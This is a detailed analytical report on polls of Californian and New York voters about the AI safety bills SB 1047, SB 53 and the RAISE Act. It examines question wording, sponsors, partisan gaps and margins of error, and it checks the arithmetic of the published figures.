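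Republican support for the bill was 9 points higher in the September poll, which mentioned a new state board, than in AIPI's July poll, whose main question did not mention a state body. This is somewhat surprising, because in July Republicans had been much less favorable towards the Frontier Model Division than towards duties on companies. Perhaps a brief mention of a board matters less to respondents than a separate question about one, or the September sample contained more Republicans who were sympathetic to the bill.

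Accounts differ on why the two sides worked together. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which tells the story from the supporters' side, describes the poll as the supporters' response to the Chamber's poll and calls it an "adversarial collaboration", a study designed jointly by people who disagree. The AI Policy Institute's release instead mentions criticism of earlier research that had shown widespread support for the bill. That research would include the institute's own polls.

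AIPI's release describes Ball's career but does not quote him. After the veto, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprinted, he proposed breaking the bill into smaller measures on audits, whistleblower protection and transparency, but did not discuss the poll. Ball helped write the questions, which makes it harder to dismiss the 62% as a product of slanted wording, but he did not necessarily agree with AIPI's headline or its conclusions about the bill.

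Support was lower when the pollsters gave a fuller set of arguments and asked voters which side they agreed with. In this version, opponents also argued that lawmakers should focus on AI's current harms and leave long-term risks to the national government. Voters sided with supporters by 54% to 28% overall, by 61% to 24% among Democrats and by 46% to 35% among Republicans. When the pollsters asked separately about Ball's concern over concentrated power, 54% of voters were more worried about bad actors using AI, and 31% were more worried about power concentrating in large technology companies and closed models.

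### What happened when the poll named names?

The joint poll also listed some of the people and organisations on each side. The supporters included most of the state legislature, the *Los Angeles Times*, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the California branch of the Service Employees International Union. The opponents included former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco Mayor London Breed, academic and civil society groups, and many startups and investors. Given these lists, voters sided with the supporters by 48% to 33%.

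| Joint poll, September 2024 | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Party gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support the bill | 68% | 58% | 53% | 15 |
| Agree more with supporters' arguments | 61% | Not given | 46% | 15 |
| Side with supporters, names listed | 50% | 45% | 47% | 3 |
| Side with opponents, names listed | 32% | 28% | 38% | −6 |

*Source: AI Policy Institute. The last row's gap is Democratic minus Republican opposition.*

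The Democratic share siding with supporters was 11 points lower than on the question about arguments, while the Republican share was 1 point higher. One might expect this if some Democrats followed Pelosi and Breed and some Republicans followed Musk. When voters know little about a policy, they may rely on elite cues, meaning information about which public figures back it.

The poll cannot show that the names caused the change, because the arguments changed too. In the version with names, supporters now said the bill would keep California at the forefront of AI innovation. Opponents objected to vague language and heavy burdens on startups, and no longer mentioned concentrated power or current harms. Some Democrats may have found the startup argument more persuasive than the earlier ones, regardless of who made it.

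The list also put Musk on the same side as a large union and a Democratic-majority legislature, and Pelosi on the same side as investors. This gave no clear signal to a Republican who liked Musk and disliked unions, or to a Democrat who trusted both Pelosi and the union. Even if the list as a whole changed people's answers, the result would not show which name was responsible.

A controlled test would have split the sample at random, given both halves the same arguments, and included the names for only one half. A second experiment could then have varied the names one at a time. The joint poll asked everyone the same questions, so the small party gap on this item is only weak evidence of how the names affected answers, though it is a reason to run such an experiment.

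### Did voters want the state to act at all?

Respondents to the Chamber's poll and the joint poll seem to have given opposite answers when asked whether California or the federal government should deal with AI. In the Chamber's poll, 51% said policies for safe and responsible development were best addressed at the federal level, and 25% said the state level. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34% wanted only the federal government to handle regulation.

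The same person could give both answers, by thinking a national law would be best but still wanting a state law if Congress doesn't pass one. Bold Decision asked only about the ideal arrangement, right after a question that linked state regulation to lost jobs. The joint poll's question was about what should happen without federal action, and according to AIPI's summary, its federal option included an argument that state laws would create a confusing "patchwork" that deterred innovation.

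Rosenblatt claims in a heading that Californians want the federal government, and "not California", to set AI policies. His 51% shows a preference for federal action, but it doesn't show how many of those voters would object to a state law if the federal government didn't act. The joint poll's 34% is a better estimate of that.

The Chamber's memo does not break this question down by party, and AIPI's summary of the joint poll gives only the overall figures. AIPI's July question about California leading on regulation, which Republicans favoured by a smaller margin than Democrats, is a poor substitute because the alternative it offered was lighter regulation, not federal regulation. Its wording was also loaded, since few people will defend rules that a pollster describes as "overly harsh".

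### How far did wording move the results?

The clearest evidence on wording comes from two polls taken within a week of each other. AIPI found 65% support and 25% opposition on 4 and 5 August. Bold Decision's poll for the Chamber found 28% support and 46% opposition between 9 and 12 August. Both polls surveyed Californians online about the same version of the bill, yet support differed by 37 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points on that difference. Among respondents who took a side, support was 72% in AIPI's poll and 38% in the Chamber's.

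Some of the difference may come from the samples and the answer options. Bold Decision interviewed likely voters, AIPI interviewed voters in general, and "neutral" may attract people who would not choose "not sure". AIPI's own results varied as well. Its three summer polls put support at 59%, 65% and 70%, although the description of the bill that Lovely quoted from the third is identical to July's. Support for four of the bill's elements also rose by 9 or 10 points each between July and early August:

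| Element of SB 1047 | July | Early August |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures against hazardous capabilities | 74% | 83% |
| Cybersecurity, testing and risk management | 73% | 83% |
| Emergency shutdown capability | 73% | 82% |
| Liability for catastrophic harms | 70% | 80% |

*Source: AI Policy Institute, July; AI Policy Institute, early August.*

Such an even rise suggests a change in who answered or how AIPI asked, since news about the bill would probably have affected some elements more than others. So AIPI's polls could differ by around 10 points without any known change in how it described the bill. Even allowing for a difference of that size, the Chamber's question and the one before it probably lowered support by 25 points or more.

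Binder's wording seems to have had a smaller effect in the other direction. Its 77% is 15 points above the joint poll and 18 above AIPI's July poll, but Binder also recruited its respondents differently, from the voter file, and interviewed some by phone. The academics' September poll, at 56.9% to 14.7%, supports treating the results near 60% as more realistic. The Chamber's result is about twice as far from those results as Binder's is.

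Wording's effect on the party gap is less certain. Across the four polls that asked about support for the bill and published party figures, Democratic support ranged from 68% to 82% and Republican support from 44% to 73%. Republicans may have been more sensitive to how pollsters described the bill, but a typical California sample has fewer Republicans than Democrats, so their figures would vary more from poll to poll even with identical wording.

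The gap between the parties was 9 points with Binder's one-sided description and 15 with the joint wording, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. AIPI's gap fell by twice as much, from 27 points in July to 15 in early August, even though both polls gave voters the arguments about dangerous uses and "fear mongering". These polls do not establish that balanced wording widens the gap, although naming a new regulator did produce an unusually wide one in July.

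The Chamber's unpublished party figures could help to settle this. Its question began by mentioning a new state agency, the part of the bill that Republicans had liked least. The overall figure of 28% could mean that Republicans rejected the bill heavily under that wording while Democrats remained divided, or that the threat to jobs put off both parties about equally.

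## What is known about voters' views of the two bills that became law, SB 53 and the RAISE Act?

Less is known about voters' views of these two laws than of the bill Newsom vetoed. No pollster appears to have asked Californians about SB 53 by name and published the answers by party. One pollster asked New Yorkers about the RAISE Act by name in May 2025 and reported that 82% of Republicans supported it. But his published account omits the exact question and the client, and lawmakers later rewrote the bill. The remaining evidence comes from questions about ideas similar to parts of the laws.

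### What did Californians think of the ideas in SB 53?

The closest evidence on SB 53 comes from Carnegie California, the West Coast program of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 1,601 adults whom YouGov surveyed in English and Spanish between 27 June and 24 July 2025, while the legislature was considering the bill. The margin of error is 3.4 points. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, funded the survey, and Carnegie's team says that it alone decided the questions and methods. None of the funders of the SB 1047 polls was involved.

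In this survey, 77% of respondents agreed that the government should require AI companies to run safety tests on their most advanced systems and set out in detail how they would prevent harm; 57% of respondents agreed strongly. Carnegie's paper does not break down this answer by party, although it does so for several other questions.

| Carnegie California survey, summer 2025 | All | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap (points) |
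|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government should require safety tests and a detailed safety plan | 77% | Not given | Not given | Not known |
| State protection for tech whistleblowers who report unlawful uses of AI | 79% | 86% | 84% | 2 |
| Making AI safe needs a nationwide effort | 67% | 76% | 68% | 8 |
| Safety should come before innovation (strongly agree) | 53% | 60% | 46% | 14 |
| Public policy to protect workers from losing jobs to AI | 69% | 79% | 58% | 21 |
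| Public computing platform created by the state | 45% | 56% | Below 42% | Over 14 |

*Source: Klaus and colleagues. They report that 42% of Republicans opposed the computing platform and that this was the largest group, so fewer than 42% supported it.*

The first half of the question about tests and plans goes further than SB 53, which makes large developers publish a safety plan but sets no standard for their testing. Because Carnegie put both halves into one question, people who wanted only the plan could not say so. People also tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them, particularly when they hear no opposing argument.

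Carnegie asked what "the government" should do without specifying whether it meant state or federal. Republicans in AIPI's July 2024 poll were much less keen than Democrats on California taking the lead, so a Republican could agree that the government should require tests and still prefer that Congress write the rule.

Republican support for the combined requirement was probably above half. In AIPI's July 2024 poll, 59% of California Republicans wanted companies to test large models for catastrophic harm, and in the Carnegie survey clear majorities of Republicans backed the whistleblower policy and a nationwide safety effort. But those were different questions, and the overall figure of 77% doesn't show whether most Republicans supported the combined requirement. If Republicans were a quarter of the sample, 77% could mean 80% of everyone else and 68% of Republicans, or 87% of everyone else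 and 47% of Republicans.

The whistleblower question provides the best evidence of Republican support for a provision of SB 53. It is also the only one of these questions on which support was nearly equal between the parties, though 71% of Democrats were strongly in favour, compared with 56% of Republicans. The policy Carnegie asked about was broader than the law in one respect, because it covered technology companies in general and any use of AI that broke the law. SB 53 protects people who call out dangerous behaviour at AI companies of any size, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

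Support for whistleblowers was higher in both parties than the 79% for the whole sample, so people outside the two parties must have been less supportive. Many of them were probably not voters. Support was 83% among registered voters and 60% among adults who were not registered. A survey of all adults can therefore understate voters' support, and may have done so for the tests and plans as well.

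The paper contains at least one mistake. It reports that 97% of people aged 45 and over strongly agreed that AI safety needs a nationwide effort, as did 69% of younger people. Both figures are higher than the 67% of the whole sample who agreed at all, which is impossible. The party figures for the same question are believable, but they deserve some caution because they come from the same passage.

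Republicans were least favourable towards the public computing platform, which resembles SB 53's CalCompute. In AIPI's poll a year earlier, they had supported a public cloud platform by 46% to 15%, but now more of them opposed one than supported it. Some may have changed their minds, but the descriptions also differed. Carnegie described the platform's goal as making AI "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable for all", and the last few words may have sounded like a Democratic programme. SB 53 combined a provision that Republicans liked as much as Democrats did with another that most Republicans did not support, and nobody has published a measure of how they weighed the two.

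Californians worried more about privacy and deepfakes than about the kinds of catastrophe that SB 53 addresses. Asked which risks concerned them greatly, 72% chose intrusions on privacy and 38% chose AI's use in chemical, biological or radiological weapons. TechEquity's *How Californians Feel About AI* (2025) reports a similar pattern among 1,400 California adults surveyed from 29 April to 8 May 2025, with 64% concerned about deepfakes and 34% about AI taking control of nuclear weapons. TechEquity, which commissioned the survey, campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies. The survey also found that 70% wanted strong laws and thought voluntary rules did not go far enough.

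TechEquity's summary gives little information by party. It reports that 59% of Californians feared the wealthiest would take most of AI's benefits, and describes this fear as common to Democrats and Republicans. Diffusion, the research firm that ran the survey, puts the Republican figure at 55% in its *California AI Compass*. A Republican who holds this view about who gains from AI might favour taxes, competition law or nothing at all rather than a safety law.

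### Would a Republican district keep the law?

In May 2026, with SB 53 in force, the Tech Oversight Project commissioned a poll of voters in California's 23rd congressional district. The district's representative, Republican Jay Obernolte, was promoting a federal bill that would override state laws on AI development. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies, opposed the bill. The group announced in *Obernolte's Constituents Oppose Congressman's Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) that 56% of those surveyed opposed weakening California's laws on catastrophic risk.

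Public Policy Polling's *California CD 23 Survey Results* (2026) gives the full questionnaire. The firm surveyed 866 people on 14 and 15 May, nine in ten by text message and the rest by landline, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. The firm describes them as likely primary voters, but the sponsor called them likely voters in its announcement, which is a larger and usually less partisan group. Of those surveyed, 41% identified as Republicans, 35% as Democrats and 24% as independents. In the 2024 presidential election, 55% had voted for Trump and 39% for Kamala Harris.

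The question was as one-sided as the Chamber of Commerce's question on SB 1047, but it favored the opposite side. Public Policy Polling told voters that Obernolte's legislation would "weaken or water down" California laws that protect people from AI's most dangerous harms, such as "massive loss to human life" and biological and chemical weapons. It then asked whether Congress should weaken these laws or keep them. Voters preferred to keep them by 56% to 16%, and 29% were not sure.

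The question did not tell voters what the laws require, what they cost companies, or why someone might prefer a single national rule. It also did not name SB 53, the main California law on catastrophic risks from AI. If the description is accurate, it is hard to see why anyone would answer "weaken," so the 29% who were not sure may be the more interesting number. Some of them perhaps suspected that the description left out the other side.

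The firm's published results do not break the answers down by party, but the make-up of the sample puts some limits on them. At least 61% of Republicans either wanted to keep the laws or were not sure, because even if everyone who chose "weaken" was a Republican, they would be only 39% of the Republicans. At least a fifth or so of Trump's voters chose "keep", because 56% of the sample chose it and everyone other than Trump's voters made up only 45%.

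The limits are wide, and a realistic guess gives the sponsor's case little support. If 75% of Democrats and 56% of independents said "keep", only about 40% of Republicans did. So most voters in a Republican district can want to keep the laws while less than half of its Republicans do, even when a pollster describes the alternative as weakening protection against mass death.

Public Policy Polling asked about two other AI issues in a similar style, which allows a comparison that the slant affects less. On weakening laws that protect children from chatbots, 58% were opposed, and 60% were against speeding up permits for data centers by bypassing local communities. These are close to the 56% on catastrophic risk. The differences were larger when the firm asked about votes:

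| A candidate who... | Less likely to vote for them | More likely | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted to weaken "potentially life-saving AI guardrails" | 43% | 9% | 23% |
| Voted to weaken chatbot protections for children and teens | 53% | 10% | 15% |
| Supported faster data centers without community input | 56% | 10% | 13% |

*Source: Public Policy Polling.*

Catastrophic risk appeared to matter less to these voters than chatbots or data centers did, although the sponsor had described it in the most alarming terms.

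The Tech Oversight Project then commissioned a companion poll in Massachusetts's 3rd district, whose Democratic congresswoman, Lori Trahan, had joined Obernolte in sponsoring the bill. The group's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports that 63% of 637 likely voters there opposed weakening laws on catastrophic risk, and that 58% would be less likely to vote for a candidate who weakened them. Those shares were 7 and 15 points higher, respectively, than in Obernolte's district.

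That 7-point difference is between districts rather than parties. Both districts contain voters of both parties, so the gap between Democrats and Republicans could be much larger. The voters also live under different state laws, and SB 53 is not a Massachusetts law. The two polls do suggest that the sponsor's message was popular in both districts and a greater threat to a politician in the Democratic one.

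### The poll behind the RAISE Act's 84%

Shelter (2025), in *84% of New Yorkers Support RAISE Act*, reports a poll that asked New York voters about the bill by name. His firm, Beacon Research, interviewed 1,002 registered voters online between 15 and 20 May 2025 and found 84% in favour and 8% against. Support was 87% among Democrats, 82% among Republicans and 71% among unaffiliated voters. The 5-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is smaller than in any of the 2024 polls that asked about SB 1047 as a whole, and Republican support is 9 points higher than in Binder's poll, the most favourable of those.

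Matthew Shelter's article appeared on the website Empire Report New York on 9 June, the same month the legislature passed the RAISE Act. In the article, which is labelled "sponsored content", Shelter tells legislators that voters will reward them for backing the bill. The article does not name its sponsor or the poll's client, who may be different. Shelter has long polled for the campaign committee of New York's Assembly Democrats, who include Alex Bores, one of the bill's two sponsors. This work gives Shelter a professional interest in the subject, but it does not show who paid for this survey.

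Beacon is an established firm. It is the Democratic half of the bipartisan team that runs Fox News' national polls, according to the channel's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). For those polls, however, the team draws a random sample from a voter file and interviews most people by phone, and Fox News links to the full results. Beacon seems to have published only Shelter's article about the RAISE Act questions.

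Shelter does not give the poll question, but he describes the bill for his readers. He writes that companies would have to test their most advanced systems before release for catastrophic risks, such as disruptions to the power grid. If the tests revealed a serious threat, companies would have to implement "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the Attorney General. This closely resembles the one-sided description, which also mentioned the power grid, that David Binder Research used when it found 77% support for SB 1047 a year earlier. If Beacon read voters a similar description, its high figures are not surprising.

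Other results in the article also suggest that voters heard mostly good things about the bill. Of the New Yorkers polled, 64% said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported the RAISE Act, and only 4% said less likely. When AIPI asked Californians a similar question about SB 1047 after giving them arguments from both sides, a quarter of Republicans said less likely. New Yorkers were somewhat less likely to think the RAISE Act would work than to support it. While 60% thought it would make families safer and 9% thought it wouldn't, nearly a third took neither view, and many of them must have supported the bill anyway.

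### Do Beacon's figures add up?

A poll's overall result is a weighted average of its groups' results, so readers can check whether the published figures are consistent. Suppose Republicans made up a share *r* of the sample, unaffiliated voters a share *u*, and Democrats the rest. Support was 87% among Democrats, 5 points lower among Republicans and 16 points lower among unaffiliated voters, so overall support was 87 − 5*r* − 16*u*. This equals 84 if 5*r* + 16*u* = 3. If Republicans were 25% of the sample, for example, unaffiliated voters were about 11%.

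New York's voter rolls are different, with Democrats outnumbering Republicans two to one, according to a statement by the Siena College pollster Steven Greenberg that The Independent quoted. If half of voters are Democrats and a quarter are Republicans, most of the remaining quarter belong to no party. Beacon's party figures average just under 82 when weighted by those shares, with the whole remaining quarter counted as unaffiliated.

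Rounding can account for part of the difference. If the true topline was 83.5 and each party figure was almost half a point higher than printed, the unaffiliated share could be as large as 17%. Minor parties could also account for a little of the difference, but not enough to close it. Even if they made up 4% of the sample and all their members supported the bill, the average would only reach about 83.

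The most likely explanation is that Beacon did not group voters by party enrolment. If it asked people which party they felt closer to, many unaffiliated voters would have counted as Democrats or Republicans, and a remainder of 11% would not be surprising. If it did use enrolment, the sample included few unaffiliated voters. Neither possibility suggests that the Republican figure of 82% is too high. If the sample matched the voter rolls and the overall figure and the other two party figures were correct, Republican support would have to be higher, at 91%.

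The figures by race are harder to explain. Shelter reports support of 97% among Black voters, 90% among white voters and 79% among Hispanic voters. If the sample contained only these three groups, more than half of it would have to be Hispanic for overall support to be 84%.

Voters of other races could have pulled the average down, but only if their support was unusually low. Suppose the sample was 60% white, 15% Black, 15% Hispanic and 10% other, which is roughly New York's electorate. The three groups that Shelter reports would account for 80.4 points of the 84% overall support, leaving 3.6 points for the others, so only 36% of them could have supported the bill. Allowing for rounding, that share could be about 45% at most. No other group in the article has support below 71%.

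By contrast, the regional figures are consistent with the overall 84%. Support was 87% in New York City, 82% in the suburbs and 83% upstate, which averages to 84% with about 40% of the sample in the city, a quarter in the suburbs and the rest upstate.

Someone may have miscopied the figure for white voters. White support of about 83% would match the topline if voters of other races answered like Hispanic voters, and it would fit the upstate results better. An error there would not directly affect the Republican figure. But it would mean nobody checked the article carefully before it was published, and readers can't check the Republican figure against the full tables.

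### How unusual is 82% among New York Republicans?

Independent polls of New Yorkers give some idea of how much support a popular policy gets from voters of each party. Siena, a university that has long polled the state, asked voters about several policies between 2024 and 2026, including two about technology companies.

| Poll | Policy | Democrats | Republicans | Independents or unaffiliated | Party gap (points) |
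|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siena, May 2024 | Limits on addictive social media feeds for children | 69% | 52% | Not given | 17 |
| Siena, May 2025 | Making subscriptions easy to cancel | 86% | 76% | 79% | 10 |
| Beacon, May 2025 | RAISE Act | 87% | 82% | 71% | 5 |
| Siena, June 2026 | One-year data center moratorium "good" for New York | 53% | 40% | 40% | 13 |

The figures on social media come from the New York State Senate's *63% of NY Voters Support Regulating Addictive Algorithms to Protect Kids Online* (2024), a press release supporting the social media bill. Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, also sponsored that bill. WAMC's *New Yorkers like some of Hochul's policies* (2025) reports the result on subscriptions. The party figures on the moratorium come from WSHU (2026), and Siena Research Institute (2026) reports a sample of 1,120 registered voters.

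According to these figures, New York Republicans in May 2025 were more enthusiastic about regulating frontier AI developers than about making subscriptions easy to cancel. That seems unlikely, because almost everyone has had trouble cancelling something, while few people have an opinion on frontier models until a pollster describes them. The result on children and social media is probably a better guide to how Republicans respond to a technology bill in a Siena poll. They supported that bill by 52% to 27%, and 52% is well below 82%.

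Beacon also found 86% support for New York Governor Hochul's car insurance proposals in a survey of 1,004 registered voters, again with agreement across the parties, according to amNY's *86% of voters back Hochul plan to cut car insurance rates*. Lower premiums are easy to support, but two results this lopsided from the same firm are a reason to see the question wording before relying on either.

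No later poll appears to have asked New Yorkers about the RAISE Act and reported their answers by party. In March 2026, Siena interviewed 810 state residents about AI by phone, text and online panel. Siena Research Institute's *NY Split on Pros and Cons of AI* (2026) reports that 43% thought AI's disadvantages were too great and 37% thought its advantages outweighed them. It also covers how people use chatbots, but includes no results on regulation. New Yorkers could be this divided about AI itself and still be nearly unanimous about testing it for catastrophic risks, as Beacon's figures imply, but Siena's survey can't confirm whether they are.

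### Which bill did the 84% support?

Campaigners soon used Beacon's result to pressure the governor. The petition *Ask Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act* repeats Shelter's description of the bill almost word for word, then states that "84% of New Yorkers support the bill's goals", whereas Shelter had written that they supported the bill itself.

The petition's version is more accurate in one way, since people who hear a short description of a bill mostly judge its aims. But even if Hochul had replaced every clause of the bill with a weaker one, campaigners on either side could still have said that 84% of voters shared its goals. The petition also extends a result for registered voters to all New Yorkers, as Shelter's headline does.

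Beacon finished its interviews before the legislature passed the bill in June, and supporters did not always describe it as Shelter had. When the Senate passed the bill, the advocacy group Accountable Tech said that firms would have to publish safety reports, disclose safety incidents and have a plan for avoiding disasters. Those are mainly duties to plan and disclose, whereas Shelter's summary stressed testing before release and safeguards against the dangers that testing revealed.

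By December the differences between versions had become the main point of dispute. Four days before Hochul's signature was announced, the Tech Oversight Project urged her in a press release, *New York Parents, Young People Mount Final Push* (2025), to sign the bill as the legislature had passed it and not to "water it down". After she signed on condition of amendments, Tech:NYC, an association of New York technology companies, called the alignment with California's law a positive step in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025). Both the campaigners and the industry saw the two versions as different, so a poll on the earlier one can't be assumed to measure support for the later one.

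It is unclear how voters would have answered a question about the final law. Its penalties are lower than the June bill's, which might reassure Republicans worried about burdens on business and disappoint Democrats who wanted a tougher law. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, and Shelter's description doesn't mention such an office. If New York Republicans are as unenthusiastic about a new state body as California Republicans were in AIPI's July 2024 poll, a question that mentioned the office could produce a wider party gap than Beacon's 5 points.

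## How certain are the Republican figures?

In AIPI's July 2024 poll, 44% of Republicans supported SB 1047, but sampling error means the true figure could have been anywhere from about 34% to 54%. The polls do show that Republicans supported the bill less than Democrats did, and that far more Republicans favoured its main duties on AI companies than opposed them, but they are too small to show whether Republicans changed their minds that summer. Other errors are harder to quantify, and many respondents probably had no opinion of the bill until a pollster described it.

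### The margin on a quarter of a sample

The AI Policy Institute gives a margin of error of 5.2 points for the July poll of 1,000 people, while a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.1. The difference presumably comes from weighting. When a pollster gives some respondents much more weight than others, the result depends heavily on a few people, and the poll is only as precise as a smaller unweighted poll.

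The design effect measures this loss. It is the factor by which weighting and sampling method enlarge a poll's variance, which is proportional to the square of the margin, so the two margins are enough to work it out:

- Design effect: (5.2 / 3.1)² ≈ 2.81
- Effective sample: 1,000 / 2.81 ≈ 355

The institute does not publish the number of Republicans in the sample. But the topline is a weighted average of the party columns, and shares of about 48% Democrats, 27% independents and 25% Republicans reproduce it closely. A quarter of 355 is about 89, which gives the Republican figure a margin of 1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56 / 89), or about 10 points. This assumes that weighting reduces precision as much for Republicans as for the whole sample. The real margin could be larger or smaller, depending on how many Republicans took part and how unevenly the institute weighted them.

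A design effect of 2.8 is high. The methods note in Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), the national YouGov poll that reused Binder's description of the bill, gives the design effect as 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. YouGov's weights had a CV of 0.37, so its design effect was about 1.14. If weighting alone explains the July margin, the CV in that poll was about 1.35, more than three times as large.

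The margin of error on a lead is wider than the margin on either share, because a respondent who switches sides changes both. Supporters led 44% to 33% among Republicans, and the margin of error on that lead is 1.96 × √((0.44 + 0.33 − 0.11²) / 89), or about 18 points. Supporters could have been 29 points ahead or 7 points behind. If Republicans had been evenly divided, samples of this size would still show one side ahead by 11 points or more nearly a quarter of the time. So the July poll alone does not establish that more Republicans supported the bill than opposed it.

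The results for the duties on developers are much more certain. Even the least popular of the five among Republicans, testing for catastrophic harm, led by 59% to 13%, with a margin of error of about 15 points on that lead. Majority Republican support for testing is less certain, because the 59% figure has a 10-point margin of error and could be as low as 49%. Republicans favored the Frontier Model Division by 36% to 23%, but that lead is within its margin of error.

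### Did Republican support rise in August?

AIPI's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* reports a margin of 4.9 points, which implies a design effect of 2.5 and an effective sample of about 400. If a quarter of that sample was again Republican, the August figure of 57% has a margin of about 10 points. The apparent rise of 13 points is slightly less than the margin on a change between the two polls, which combines both errors and is about 14 points (√(10.3² + 9.7²)).

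The 13-point rise in Republican support is just inside the margin of error for the difference between the two polls. If Republican opinion had not changed, two such polls would still differ by 13 points or more about 7% of the time. The rise is weak evidence that Republicans warmed to the bill, but its lack of statistical significance does not prove that their views stayed the same.

The same calculation for all four polls, assuming that Republicans were a quarter of each sample, gives these ranges:

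| Poll, 2024 | Republican support | Implied design effect | Effective number of Republicans | Margin (points) | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 73% | 1.0 | 200 | 6 | 67–79% | David Binder Research |
| July | 44% | 2.8 | 89 | 10 | 34–54% | AI Policy Institute |
| Early August | 57% | 2.5 | 100 | 10 | 47–67% | AIPI |
| September, with Dean Ball | 53% | 1.3 | 196 | 7 | 46–60% | AI Policy Institute |

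The May poll looks the most precise partly because its stated margin doesn't account for weighting. That margin, 3.5 points on 800 interviews, is exactly what a simple random sample would give. The same is true of the 3.09 points that Rosenblatt reports for the Chamber of Commerce's poll and the 2.4 points in USC's *Katie Porter early frontrunner for California governor* (2024), the release that contained the academics' result on SB 1047. AIPI's wider margins in July and August are more realistic.

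*Californians and Their Government* (2024), from the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), a research organisation, is a better guide to how precise a careful California poll can be. Its September survey of 1,071 likely voters had a margin of error of 3.7 points after accounting for weighting, which implies a design effect of about 1.5. If Binder's poll had the same design effect, its margin of error for Republicans would be nearly 8 points instead of 6.

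The September figure also calls for some caution. The AI Policy Institute lists the same weighting variables for both polls, but September's stated margin implies a design effect less than half as large as July's. The September sample may have needed less correction, or the institute may have calculated the margin differently. With July's design effect, the September margin for Republicans would also be 10 points.

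None of this explains the 29-point gap between Binder's 73% and July's 44%. The margin of error for the difference is about 12 or 13 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### What can pooling add?

Combining polls reduces sampling error by increasing the number of interviews. AIPI's three polls together have an effective sample of about 385 Republicans, whose average support was 52%, with a margin of error of 5 points. The three results are also compatible with a single level of support, because chance would produce differences this large nearly one time in five even if support had not changed. So the best single estimate from AIPI's questions is that about half of California Republicans supported the bill.

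Adding Binder's poll raises the average to 59% and cuts the margin of error to 4 points, the smallest so far. But only one of the four polls' own figures falls within the resulting range of 55% to 63%. The extra interviews reduced the sampling error, but the margin doesn't include the error from question wording, which is larger.

One way to account for uncertainty from question wording is to treat the four questions as a sample of all the questions a pollster might have asked. Their Republican results average 57%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. With only four questions, the margin of error on that average is about 19 points, so the average across all possible wordings could be from 38% to 76%. Even that range understates the uncertainty, because pollsters did not pick the wordings at random, and supporters of AI regulation were behind all four.

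Pooling the polls gives a better estimate of the party gap than of Republican support. Democrats and Republicans in the same poll heard the same description, so any wording that raises support equally in both parties doesn't affect the gap. The four gaps were 9, 27, 15 and 15 points. Weighted by precision, and with the July party shares applied to every poll, they average about 14 points with a margin of 5, and chance could plausibly explain the variation between them. A description that appealed more to one party would still distort the gap.

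### How accurate are opt-in panels?

AIPI used opt-in online panels, which people join by choice. To test such panels, the Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to six online samples of about 5,000 American adults each in 2021 and compared the answers with reliable government data on 28 subjects such as health and work. Pew's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports that the three opt-in samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average, compared with 2.6 for the three panels that had recruited people at random. Samples that large have little sampling error, so a bigger opt-in poll would not have solved the problem.

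Nobody can check opinions of SB 1047 against official data, so the 5.8 points cannot simply be added to AIPI's margins. The error also varied by group in Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, averaging 11.2 points for adults under 30 and 10.8 for Hispanic adults, but only 2.6 for people aged 65 and over. Republicans tend to be older than Democrats and are less often Hispanic, which may make their figures somewhat more reliable, but Pew did not report the error by party.

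Pollsters disagree about how much this matters. A task force of their professional association concluded in 2010 that opt-in samples were "generally less accurate", but a later one noted their good record in elections and the progress in sampling methods, according to *The Accuracy of Measurements*. In *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, Enns and Marshall (2026) argue that random recruitment no longer guarantees an accurate survey. They work for a firm that sells both opt-in and randomly recruited samples. If they are right, Binder's voter-file sample deserves less automatic trust, but that wouldn't make AIPI's panels more accurate.

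### Respondents who say yes to everything

Pew attributed much of the opt-in error to "bogus respondents", people who make little effort to answer truthfully and usually want the reward. In the 2021 samples, 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% to 2% of those on the random panels. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports that one in ten of 11,114 opt-in respondents interviewed in November 2024 claimed to have visited the International Space Station.

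Bogus respondents affect opinion questions too. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020) found that they tended to approve of whatever the survey asked about. In a follow-up experiment, they sought out the positive answer even when it wasn't listed first, and more than nine in ten passed an attention check. AIPI weighted its July sample partly by "survey engagement" but did not explain the measure in its results, so it is unclear whether the weighting would have reduced these respondents' influence.

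Respondents who would support any proposal raise a support figure by a limited amount. If they make up 7% of Republicans in a sample and 40% of the rest truly support a bill, the poll would show 44% support. The effect is too small to make a bill that most Republicans dislike appear to have the support of three-quarters of them. Honest respondents also tend to agree with a proposal as described, which probably raised support most on Binder's one-sided question, but that tendency is harder to measure.

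Careless respondents also favour answers near the top of a list. Across 13 questions in Mercer's test, an answer gained about 7 points on average when it came first instead of last. The AI Policy Institute prints "support" above "oppose" in its July results and does not say whether it varied the order for respondents. If everyone saw "support" first, its support figures could be a few points too high in every party.

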